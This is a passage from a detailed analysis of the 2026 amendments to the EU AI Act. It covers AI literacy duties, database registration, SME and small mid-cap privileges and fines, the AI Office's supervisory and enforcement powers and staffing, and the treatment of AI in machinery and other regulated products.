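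The AI literacy duty was probably less of a burden than the Commission implied. In its own questions and answers, the Commission told companies that they did not have to measure their employees' knowledge, and in a separate FAQ it said they did not need outside training or certificates. Still, nobody had defined a "sufficient" level of literacy, so a cautious company may have paid for more training than an authority would have demanded.

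In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep companies' AI literacy duty and said any new task for governments should complement it. A ministry can publish a free course, but it does not know which AI tools a supermarket chain gives its recruiters, and it cannot make the recruiters attend.

The delay made this objection more pressing. The Commission had pointed out that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to assign oversight to trained people, but that duty doesn't start until 2 December 2027. If Article 4 had become a task for governments in July 2026, the chain would have had no duty under the Act for the next sixteen months to train the recruiters who use its CV-screening tool.

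Parliament secured the reversal. Literacy was a central point of contention when its committees voted in March, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). Niestadt reports that the committees wanted companies to support their staff's AI literacy, and the Commission and member states to promote it in society at large. The full Parliament then backed the duty for companies, according to its summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Niestadt lists no comparable change by the Council.

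In the final text, the European Parliament and Council repeated much of the Commission's reasoning, including the point about smaller enterprises, but chose to soften the duty rather than remove it. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed this as a pragmatic adjustment. AI Campus is a learning platform for AI courses, so it has an interest in companies needing them.

Companies should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Showing every employee the same short video would still be a poor approach, because the company has to consider what its staff already know, where they use the AI and whom it affects. Recruiters, unlike warehouse staff who use AI to plan delivery routes, need to understand that AI scoring of candidates can penalise women for career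 breaks.

The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must recommend common objectives. Neither task has a deadline.

A breach of Article 4 is unlikely to be expensive for most companies. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, but the Act does not list it among the duties that carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, so each member state chooses its own penalty. However, the AI Office may fine the companies it supervises up to that maximum for breaching any provision that applies to them, including Article 4.

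### Registration of systems declared not high-risk

A provider decides for itself whether its Annex III system qualifies for one of the exceptions for harmless uses. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that claims an exception has to document its assessment before the sale (Article 6(4)) and register itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is public (Article 49(2)).

The Commission wanted to keep the documentation requirement but abolish the registration requirement. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them would be a disproportionate burden.

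Only the provider has said that the system poses no significant risk. The provider keeps this assessment in its own files, and authorities can request it only if they know the system exists. The data protection authorities warned that abolishing registration would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim an exception they were not entitled to.

The history of the exceptions supports this objection. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, treated every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament and Council added the exceptions later, along with safeguards that included registration. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could disturb the delicate balance of those negotiations. Keeping the exceptions while dropping public registration would have disturbed it.

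The Council reinstated registration in its mandate, and Parliament's committees did the same. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* calls the Council's change significant, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that the Council's position reflected some of the data protection authorities' concerns. In recital 22, Parliament and the Council call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

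They left Articles 6(4) and 49(2) as they were and shortened the form instead. The list in Section B of Annex VIII had nine items, and they deleted two of them, whose old wording is preserved in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*:

- a short summary of the grounds on which the provider considers the system not to be high-risk (point 7)
- the member states in which the provider has placed the system on the market, put it into service or made it available (point 9)

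The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires the provider to enter its contact details and those of any representative, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the exception the provider relies on, and whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

Suppose a company sells a program that converts CVs into a single file format and registers it as performing a narrow procedural task. A journalist, a trade union or a rejected applicant can look up the entry and compare the stated purpose with the company's advertising. If the company advertises that the program lists the most promising candidates first, the entry is probably wrong, because ranking candidates is a high-risk use. The journalist can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can demand the full assessment. Under Article 80, the authority can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules,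 and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them faces a fine.

Under the old form, the journalist could also have read a summary of the company's reasons, but the new form gives the conclusion without them. Many companies could plausibly claim that their program performs a "narrow procedural task", and the summary might have shown whether this one had considered, for instance, that its program drops parts of a CV it cannot read. A trade union in Poland also cannot tell from the new entry whether the program is on sale there. Neither version of the form names the customers, so an applicant cannot use the database to find out whether a particular employer uses the program.

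Deleting the list of countries is easier to defend than deleting the summary of grounds. Providers must keep their entries up to date, so they would have had to change the list whenever they entered a new market. The summary would have taken very little extra work, because providers have to write down their reasoning anyway, and it was the most useful item for anyone who wanted to check a provider's claim.

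Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. According to the text of *Article 49* on compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, that section does not include the exception the provider relies on, so even the authorities have to ask for it. The amending regulation did not change this paragraph of Article 49, so it still refers to the deleted point 9.

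Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, so systems already on sale when the exceptions start to apply on 2 December 2027 will probably never appear in the database.

### Simpler paperwork for smaller companies

The 2024 Act already gave SMEs certain privileges. The Commission wanted to extend most of them to small mid-caps, which it described as fast-growing, innovative companies that struggle with administrative work much as SMEs do. Without the extension, a company that outgrew the SME class would face the rules for large enterprises all at once. The Commission estimated that the change would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies.

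The amending regulation contains no size limits of its own. It refers to two Commission recommendations, one from 2003 for SMEs and one from May 2025 for small mid-caps. A company has to stay below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits:

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise (the smallest SMEs) | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
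| SME | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750, and not an SME | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

The figures of a parent company generally count too, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

Parliament and Council accepted some of the extension and limited the rest:

| Privilege | AI Act of 2024 | Proposal | Amending regulation |
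|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Microenterprises without partner or linked enterprises | All SMEs | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises |
| Lower maximum fine for prohibited practices | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps | SMEs |
| Lower maximum fine for other listed breaches | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps | SMEs and small mid-caps |

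The Commission must produce a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The form covers the same subjects as the full documentation, so a small mid-cap that sells a CV-screening tool still has to describe its training data and tests, but in less detail.

Simplified quality management lets a company meet certain elements of Article 17 in an easier way. The Commission must issue guidelines specifying which elements qualify. Small mid-caps do not have this option. Like every provider, however, they may adapt their quality management to their size, and the amending regulation now mentions them expressly in that rule.

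The proposal dropped the condition about partner and linked enterprises, but Parliament and Council restored it. A start-up with forty employees therefore cannot use the simplified system if, for example, a software group owns 30% of its shares. The condition makes sense if the aim is to help companies that cannot turn to a larger partner's compliance department.

One obvious objection to all these privileges is that a small company's AI system can do as much harm as a large company's. A company with sixty employees can sell a hiring tool that scores millions of applicants. Parliament and Council partly addressed this objection by keeping a sentence in Article 17 that requires every provider to respect the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance. A provider therefore cannot use simpler paperwork as an excuse for a biased tool. But the simpler paperwork may make the bias harder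 for an authority to find, since an inspector would check the documentation first.

### What "whichever is lower" means for a fine

The Act's maximum fines, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for an SME.

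If a small mid-cap with 600 employees and a turnover of €120 million trained its hiring tool on unrepresentative data, its fine could not exceed €3.6 million, because 3% of its turnover is less than €15 million. A company with the same turnover but 900 employees is too large to qualify for the lower limit, so it could be fined up to €15 million.

The table compares these two companies with an SME that has 200 employees and a turnover of €40 million:

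| Maximum fine for | SME, €40 million turnover | Small mid-cap, €120 million turnover | Larger company, €120 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibited practice | €2.8 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| A breach of high-risk duties | €1.2 million | €3.6 million | €15 million |
| Misleading information | €0.4 million | €1.2 million | €7.5 million |

The first row shows the main change to the proposal. The Commission would have applied the lower figure to small mid-caps for every kind of breach, so the company in the example would have risked a fine of at most €8.4 million for a prohibited practice. The new Article 99(6a) excludes prohibited practices, so the limit is €35 million, more than a quarter of the company's annual turnover. The change probably came from Parliament, since Niestadt mentions that its committees made minor changes to the rules on fines.

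The recitals do not explain the omission, but it is easy to justify. The Commission justified the privileges as a way to reduce administrative burden, and a company can refrain from social scoring or from reading its employees' emotions without a compliance department. By the same reasoning, SMEs should not have a lower limit on fines for prohibited practices either, but the 2024 Act gave them one and they kept it.

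The result fits poorly with the aim of easing companies' growth. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. Once it becomes a small mid-cap, that maximum rises tenfold. For other breaches, the increase now comes only when the company outgrows the small mid-cap class.

All these figures are maximums. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how large the company is. Member states must also consider the economic viability of SMEs and small mid-caps, including in cases of prohibited practices.

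### The monitoring plan

The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of compulsory elements, for providers' plans to monitor their high-risk systems after the sale. The Commission proposed to issue guidance instead, so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation.

A binding template would have specified exactly what a small provider had to write and made it easier for authorities to compare plans. The Commission's draft replaced it with guidance, without committing to a template or a date. Parliament and Council accepted guidance but added a template and a date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. Because the template is voluntary, the maker of the CV-screening tool could build on its existing process for customer complaints and add a regular comparison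 of men's and women's scores.

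## Supervision moved to the Commission's AI Office

National authorities supervise most AI systems under the AI Act. The amending regulation makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Parliament and Council accepted the Commission's idea but added exceptions. They also wrote the AI Office's powers into the law, whereas the Commission had wanted to define them later in an act of its own.

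### Who supervises which system

The 2024 version of Article 75 let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities. The new version makes the AI Office "exclusively competent". It also covers systems whose provider belongs to the same group of companies as the model's provider. The Commission's proposal had required a single provider, so a group that developed its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another might have remained under national supervision.

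The European Parliament and Council listed four exceptions. Even if the system and the model come from the same company or group, national authorities remain responsible for a system that:

- relates to a product under one of the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, a lift or a car
- serves critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), for example as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity
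- comes from a law enforcement authority, a border management authority or a financial institution, "insofar as" it falls under Article 74(6)
- helps courts to research or apply the law (the part of point 8 of Annex III on the administration of justice)

The proposal had contained only the exception for products. Parliament and Council justified the wider list mainly by the existing specialised supervision in some sectors. For example, a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on its own model answers to its financial supervisor. That exception is carelessly worded. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so a literal reading would leave police and border authorities with no exception.

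Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". The AI Office supervises any AI system that forms part of one of these services, whoever developed the model, and even if the system uses no general-purpose model. None of the four exceptions applies to these systems.

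| System | Supervisor of the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the developer of its model | AI Office | Same provider for system and model |
| Start-up's CV-screening tool built on another company's model | National authority | Different providers |
| Recommender inside a very large video platform | AI Office | Part of a designated platform |
| Medical device with AI | National authority | Annex I product, even if the manufacturer developed the model |

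According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so it falls under the AI Office on both grounds. But the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A national authority therefore supervises a supermarket chain whose recruiters use ChatGPT.

The start-up's supervisor could change even if its tool kept doing the same job. The AI Office would take over if the start-up switched to its own general-purpose model, if the developer of its current model bought the company, or if a very large professional network built the tool into its site.

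The AI Act contains few requirements for the video recommender, since suggesting videos is not a high-risk use. The AI Office would mainly check that the recommender does not break the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on harmful manipulation. Recital 32 makes the platform's risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for any review. In an analysis that Uuk summarises, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. That will be difficult, because the recital lets the teams use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

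### How the AI Office can investigate and punish

The proposal would have given the AI Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority and left the details, including fines, to a later implementing act. The Commission would therefore have drafted the rules its own officials would follow when conducting searches and imposing penalties. Parliament and Council instead set out these rules in Articles 75a to 75d and left the Commission to specify only matters such as limitation periods and access to case files.

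If the AI Office suspects, for example, that a chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine, it can begin with a simple request for information. The provider may decline to answer, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the provider must answer correctly and completely. The AI Office can also order the provider to preserve data, give access to the system and explain how it works.

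AI Office officials may inspect the provider's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check only whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, not whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

The provider can offer commitments, such as displaying a clear notice at the start of every conversation. The AI Office may make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks its commitments, the facts change or the provider supplied false information. If the provider offers no acceptable commitments, the AI Office sends it preliminary findings. It can then establish a breach, order the provider to correct it and impose a fine within the Act's usual limits.

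If the provider still does not comply, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day, or €15 million after thirty days. These penalties also apply to a company that refuses an inspection or ignores a formal information request. The AI Office may also charge the company the full cost of its work on a breach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the main changes for businesses.

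Companies have a right to defend themselves and to see the case file, on terms they negotiate with the AI Office. They cannot see its internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, with the company's name and any penalty.

### Separate powers over general-purpose models

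Articles 75 to 75d concern AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. The AI Office's powers over the models inside these systems come from other parts of the Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can demand documentation, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

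The duties differ too. Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training material, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains. Providers of models with systemic risks must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office uses its powers over models if a company publishes no summary of its training material, and its powers over systems if the same company's chatbot poses as a human.

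The AI Office began using its powers over models within weeks. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

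### What national authorities can still do

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can use Article 75(2a) to ask the AI Office to take up the case, but it cannot take up the case itself. The request goes through the country's single point of contact and must name the company, describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for the suspicion. Within four months, the AI Office must announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

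The time limit applies only to this first reply. Suppose Poland's authority reported on 1 March 2028 that a CV-ranking function in a model developer's own chatbot disadvantages women. The AI Office would have to reply by 1 July but would have no deadline for finishing an investigation. If the Office declined to investigate, the Polish authority could not pursue the developer instead. It could still act against Polish employers who used the function and broke their duties as deployers.

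Article 75a also lets an authority send a request if it merely has "reason to suspect" a breach, but the article sets no deadline for the reply. An authority that wants an answer within four months should therefore meet the stricter conditions of Article 75(2a).

Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report serious incidents directly to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. The Office must also notify a national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market or withdraws it from that market.

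The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale, which in practice mainly concerns biometric systems. It must assign these assessments to notified bodies, whereas the proposal would have let the Commission do them itself.

### Access to documents for equality bodies

The amending regulation also changes how public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents under Article 77. Under the 2024 version, they could request the documentation on an Annex III system directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now ask that authority, which must give them access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the company.

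The Commission presented this as a clarification that would strengthen cooperation between authorities. Companies may benefit, because several bodies will be less likely to ask them for the same file. But an equality body that suspects a CV-screening tool of discrimination will have to go through another authority, which may have other priorities.

Parliament and Council reduced this risk by requiring the authority to act "without undue delay" and to supply the material in machine-readable form. They also confirmed in recital 36 that equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. The change therefore matters most in countries where equality bodies have weak powers of their own. The new article is broader than the old one in one respect, since it is no longer limited to Annex III systems.

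If the AI Office supervises the system, it replaces the market surveillance authority, so an equality body would presumably have to send its request to the Office. The four-month limit does not apply to such requests.

### The case for and against central supervision

The European Commission argued in the financial statement attached to its proposal that a single supervisor would reduce the risk of conflicting decisions and spare companies from dealing with several regulators. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that works the same way in all 27 member states. The Commission also pointed to the expertise of the AI Office, which already evaluates models and can examine a chatbot together with the model inside it. Member states, by contrast, struggle to recruit specialists, and some were late in naming their authorities.

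However, the AI Office is only partly the single regulator that was promised. It may accept a chatbot developer's instructions on human oversight, but a national authority may still find that an employer who followed them did not supervise the tool properly. The Commission's platform team and the data protection authorities may also have questions about the same product.

Another drawback is that when a rejected job applicant uses the AI Office's complaints channel, the Office is likely to know less about her country's labour market and equality law than a national authority would.

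The AI Office's place inside the Commission also raises doubts about its political independence. The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. The AI Office belongs to a Commission department that also promotes the European AI industry, and it works under a politically appointed commissioner. A large fine against an American chatbot developer could become an issue in trade talks, which the Commission conducts.

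In September 2026 the New York Times reported, according to Uuk's summary, that the commissioners had not yet decided whether to step up AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. National authorities can come under pressure too, especially if the company involved is a major employer in their country. But when the AI Office turns down a national authority's request, it has to give its reasons only to that country's contact point, so the public may never learn of the refusal.

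### Fifty-three posts and a recruitment drive

The Commission estimated that the new tasks, including an EU-level testing environment, would require 53 full-time posts. It planned to fill 15 by moving existing staff and create 38 new ones. Its budget already included 48 contract and seconded staff for six months of 2026.

The main recruitment drive is running later than that. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract jobs during 2027, subject to the budget. That is close to the 38 new posts, but the recruits will join two units that also enforce the rules for models. According to Politis, those units had a combined 71 employees in summer 2026.

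Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that the AI Office as a whole had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models.

Parliament and Council asked in recital 29 for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the advertised jobs start with a one-year contract and can last six years at most, so the AI Office will regularly lose people it has trained. Low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states also make hiring harder, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The new Article 64(3) requires adequate resources for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

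Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for full enforcement of the rules on advanced AI, has recommended having at least 160 people supervising models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the Commission fills all 40 jobs and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people to cover both models and systems.

The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the AI Office some time to catch up. Until December 2027, its work on systems is mainly to enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties. But people hired in the second half of 2027 would have only a few months to learn the job before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

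## AI in machinery and other regulated products

A company that builds AI into a machine or a medical device has to follow both the product's safety law and the AI Act. Manufacturers complained that they would have to prove the same things twice. In response, Parliament and the Council removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, told the Commission to identify where other product laws already protect people equally well, and narrowed the term "safety component", which partly determines whether AI in a product is high-risk.

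None of these changes was in the European Commission's proposal, whose title did not yet mention the Machinery Regulation.

### The complaint about double regulation

During the negotiations, Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machine builders' association, called the omnibus the last chance to prevent "burdensome double regulation" of AI in machinery, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. In comments on a draft from the Council presidency, VDMA insisted that at least the Machinery Regulation move to Section B of Annex I. It preferred the original Act to a half-measure that it believed would only add confusion.

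DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry association, led a joint letter making the same demand, and over 50 associations signed it. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical SME would save up to €600,000 in its first year.

That description goes too far. Under the 2024 Act, manufacturers of Section A products already covered the AI requirements in the assessment required by product law, and could add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. They did face two sets of requirements, and the standards for the AI requirements were missing. The savings figure is based on a paper from the German AI Association, itself an industry body. Machine makers will still have to meet comparable AI requirements from August 2028, so they avoid the cost of duplication but still have to pay to make the AI safe.

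Parliament had asked to move every product law in Section A, but governments did not support this, so the negotiators settled on machinery alone. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal left out medical devices, although the Commission had proposed a remedy for that sector in December 2025, in a separate reform of medical device law. Parliament and Council justified the exception by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector". They did not explain why this reasoning does not also apply to lifts or medical devices.

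### Which AI in a robot is a safety component

Suppose a company sells a robot arm that moves parts around a factory. One AI function stops the arm when the cameras detect that a person has come too close. Another reduces the robot's electricity use.

The 2024 definition of a safety component covered components with a "safety function" and those whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. It did not define "safety function". Parliament and Council added that a component has one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety.

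They also wrote three new paragraphs into Article 6:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** brings such AI back in if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the outside assessment that a product must require before its AI can be high-risk. An assessment required solely because of other risks, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

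The collision-avoidance function is a safety component under both versions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost the same example. The energy-saving function is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what happens when it fails:

| AI function | 2024 definition | Amended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the arm when a person comes close | Safety component | Safety component |
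| Schedules standby periods; a fault only wastes electricity | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |
| Changes the arm's path and speed to save power; a fault could injure a worker | Safety component | Safety component |
| Does the same in a sealed cell; a fault could only damage goods | Safety component | Probably not a safety component |

The last row shows the clearest narrowing. Article 3(14) still mentions property, but under Article 6(1b) optimisation software counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Otherwise the new wording stays close to the Commission's reading of the old definition. In the draft guidelines, for example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

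Trade unions fear that a narrower definition could exclude important systems. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so the emergency brake does not engage. That brake would still be a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injury. A system that only warns the driver is a harder case. Its manufacturer could call it user assistance and argue that a failure leaves the driver no worse off than having no system, but a driver who relies on the warning may be looking elsewhere when it fails.

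Article 6(1c) mainly helps makers of connected devices. The Radio Equipment Directive lets them assess the safety of their products themselves, so any compulsory outside check usually concerns something else, such as the use of radio frequencies. AI in many of these devices will therefore not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

### When a robot needs an outside assessment

A robot's collision-avoidance function is high-risk only if the robot also needs an outside assessment. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation determines which machines need one. The regulation's strictest list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" and machines with such systems built in, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026)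 confirms that a notified body must assess products on that list.

The robot's collision-avoidance function is therefore high-risk if it keeps learning. Its status is less clear if the company trains the model once and then freezes it, because manufacturers and regulators have not agreed on what "self-evolving" means. With a frozen model, the company might be able to do its own assessment of the robot, and the AI would then not be high-risk even though a worker's safety depends on it.

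For machines with built-in learning systems, the regulation requires the outside check "in respect only of those systems" that ensure safety functions. The energy-saving software could injure someone by changing the arm's path, but it does not perform a safety function. It is also unclear, then, whether a check limited to the collision-avoidance function would make the energy-saving software high-risk.

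The number of machine categories that require outside assessment therefore matters as much as the definition of a safety component. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, points out that legislators cut this number from 25 to six when they negotiated the Machinery Regulation in 2023. However, two of the six concern machine learning.

### How the AI requirements will reach machinery

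If machinery had stayed in Section A, the robot's maker would have had to meet the full high-risk requirements for its collision-avoidance function from 2 August 2028. For products in Section B, only the classification rule, a new article on testing and some final provisions apply directly.

The Commission must instead adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The amending regulation requires these acts to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, such as those on data, logging and human oversight, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after the sale and incident reporting. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act.

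That instruction is stronger than the one for aviation, which is also in Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. The amending regulation extended this instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law but set no date by which new rules must apply.

industriAll Europe nevertheless counted the machinery move among the "most alarming elements" of the May agreement and expects weaker and more fragmented protection. One loss is already visible. The move frees factories that use high-risk robots from deployers' duties under Article 26, such as informing workers, and the list of provisions that the delegated acts must reflect does not include that article. General workplace safety law still protects those workers. The Act's maximum fines for breaches of high-risk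 duties no longer apply to the robot's maker either, so penalties depend on national rules under the Machinery Regulation.

ETUC also objects that machinery is in "limbo" until 2028. Most of that gap would have existed without the move, because the AI Act's requirements for products would not have applied before August 2028. The robot's maker will also have AI rules to follow before then. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving control systems to stay within their defined task and movement space and to allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions. If the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, the recording requirement would help investigators find out why it failed.

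Some manufacturers also wanted to delay part of this sector law. Four European associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and material handling asked the Commission to postpone the compulsory outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions by at least 24 months. ETUC opposed the request in November 2025, and the associations dropped it from their updated paper in March 2026. The request weakens the argument that machinery law was ready to take over from the AI Act.

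The unions' strongest concern is what happens if the delegated acts are late or incomplete. Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. If the Commission notified them of an act on 1 April 2028, the robot's maker might not know until 1 August whether the new requirements would apply the next day. If either blocked the act, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would not automatically apply to machinery again.

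Parliament and Council allowed for delays in the standards. Until the EU has standards for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements. ETUC objects that standards can explain a legal requirement but cannot replace one. Where no standard exists, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine makers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards, and to consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

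### Limits on duplicate duties in other sectors

Eleven product laws remain in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. For these products, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's technical requirements and many of the duties of providers, importers and distributors. The Commission may limit a duty only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and if the limit does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems and duties are affected, and the conditions and extent of each limit.

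Medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks and run a quality management system. The Commission could plausibly accept these in place of parts of Articles 9 and 17 of the AI Act. Limiting Article 10 would be harder, because medical device law has no equally specific rules on training data. A skin cancer detector trained mainly on images of pale skin might pass many ordinary quality checks and still miss tumours in patients with darker skin.

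A late delegated act affects sectors differently. A lift manufacturer has to meet the AI Act in full until the Commission limits the manufacturer's duties, so a delay costs it money. Robots fall under machinery law, and workers have less protection until the Commission adds an equivalent of the Act's full requirements to that law. Manufacturers outside machinery therefore have more reason to press the Commission to meet its deadline.

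A high-risk system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, under the conditions set out in that act, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amending regulation makes it easier to find by repeating it in Article 42 of the AI Act.

### Notified bodies for products in Section A

Many manufacturers worried that adding high-risk AI to a product would force them to use a notified body. Article 43(3) now expressly rules this out where the product's own law offers a choice. For instance, a toy manufacturer may be able to assess its toy itself if it applies harmonised standards. Choosing self-assessment does not change whether the toy's AI is high-risk, because that classification depends on what the product law requires.

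This choice will be of little use for now, because it depends on standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. The only AI Act standard with legal effect by late October 2026 concerned quality management, which is not one of those requirements. Unless standards or common specifications cover them all before August 2028, the toy manufacturer will need a notified body.

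Some products, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, are high-risk both because of the type of product and because their use is listed in Annex III. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law and does not need a second assessment for the Annex III use.

Existing notified bodies for products can assess high-risk AI during the 18-month transition only if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise against certain conditions in the AI Act. They must apply for their own designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The article does not specify what happens to a body whose application is still pending on that date, and recital 18 limits its temporary power to do assessments to 18 months. A manufacturer that relies on such a body could therefore lose its assessor partway through an assessment.

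Notified bodies for machinery do not need designation under the AI Act. Parliament and Council removed machinery from Section A of Annex I, and the new list of codes for designating notified bodies has no entry for it. These bodies therefore do not have to apply, but authorities will have to use machinery law to check whether the bodies know enough about AI to assess a robot that learns.

### Testing before the sale

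Companies can test new AI systems in a regulatory sandbox. Authorities do not fine a company for breaches of the AI Act if it follows, in good faith, their guidance and the plan it agreed with them, but the company remains liable for any damage. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, and they can set one up jointly with other countries.

The sandbox rules apply to Section B products only to the extent that their sector law already includes the AI requirements. A lift manufacturer should be able to apply to a sandbox in August 2027, but the robot's maker, whose product moved to Section B, may have to wait for the Commission's delegated acts. That would leave it less time to get advice on requirements that are new to its sector.

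As the Commission proposed, the AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level, with priority access for SMEs and small mid-caps. The sandbox covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, so it will rarely help product manufacturers.

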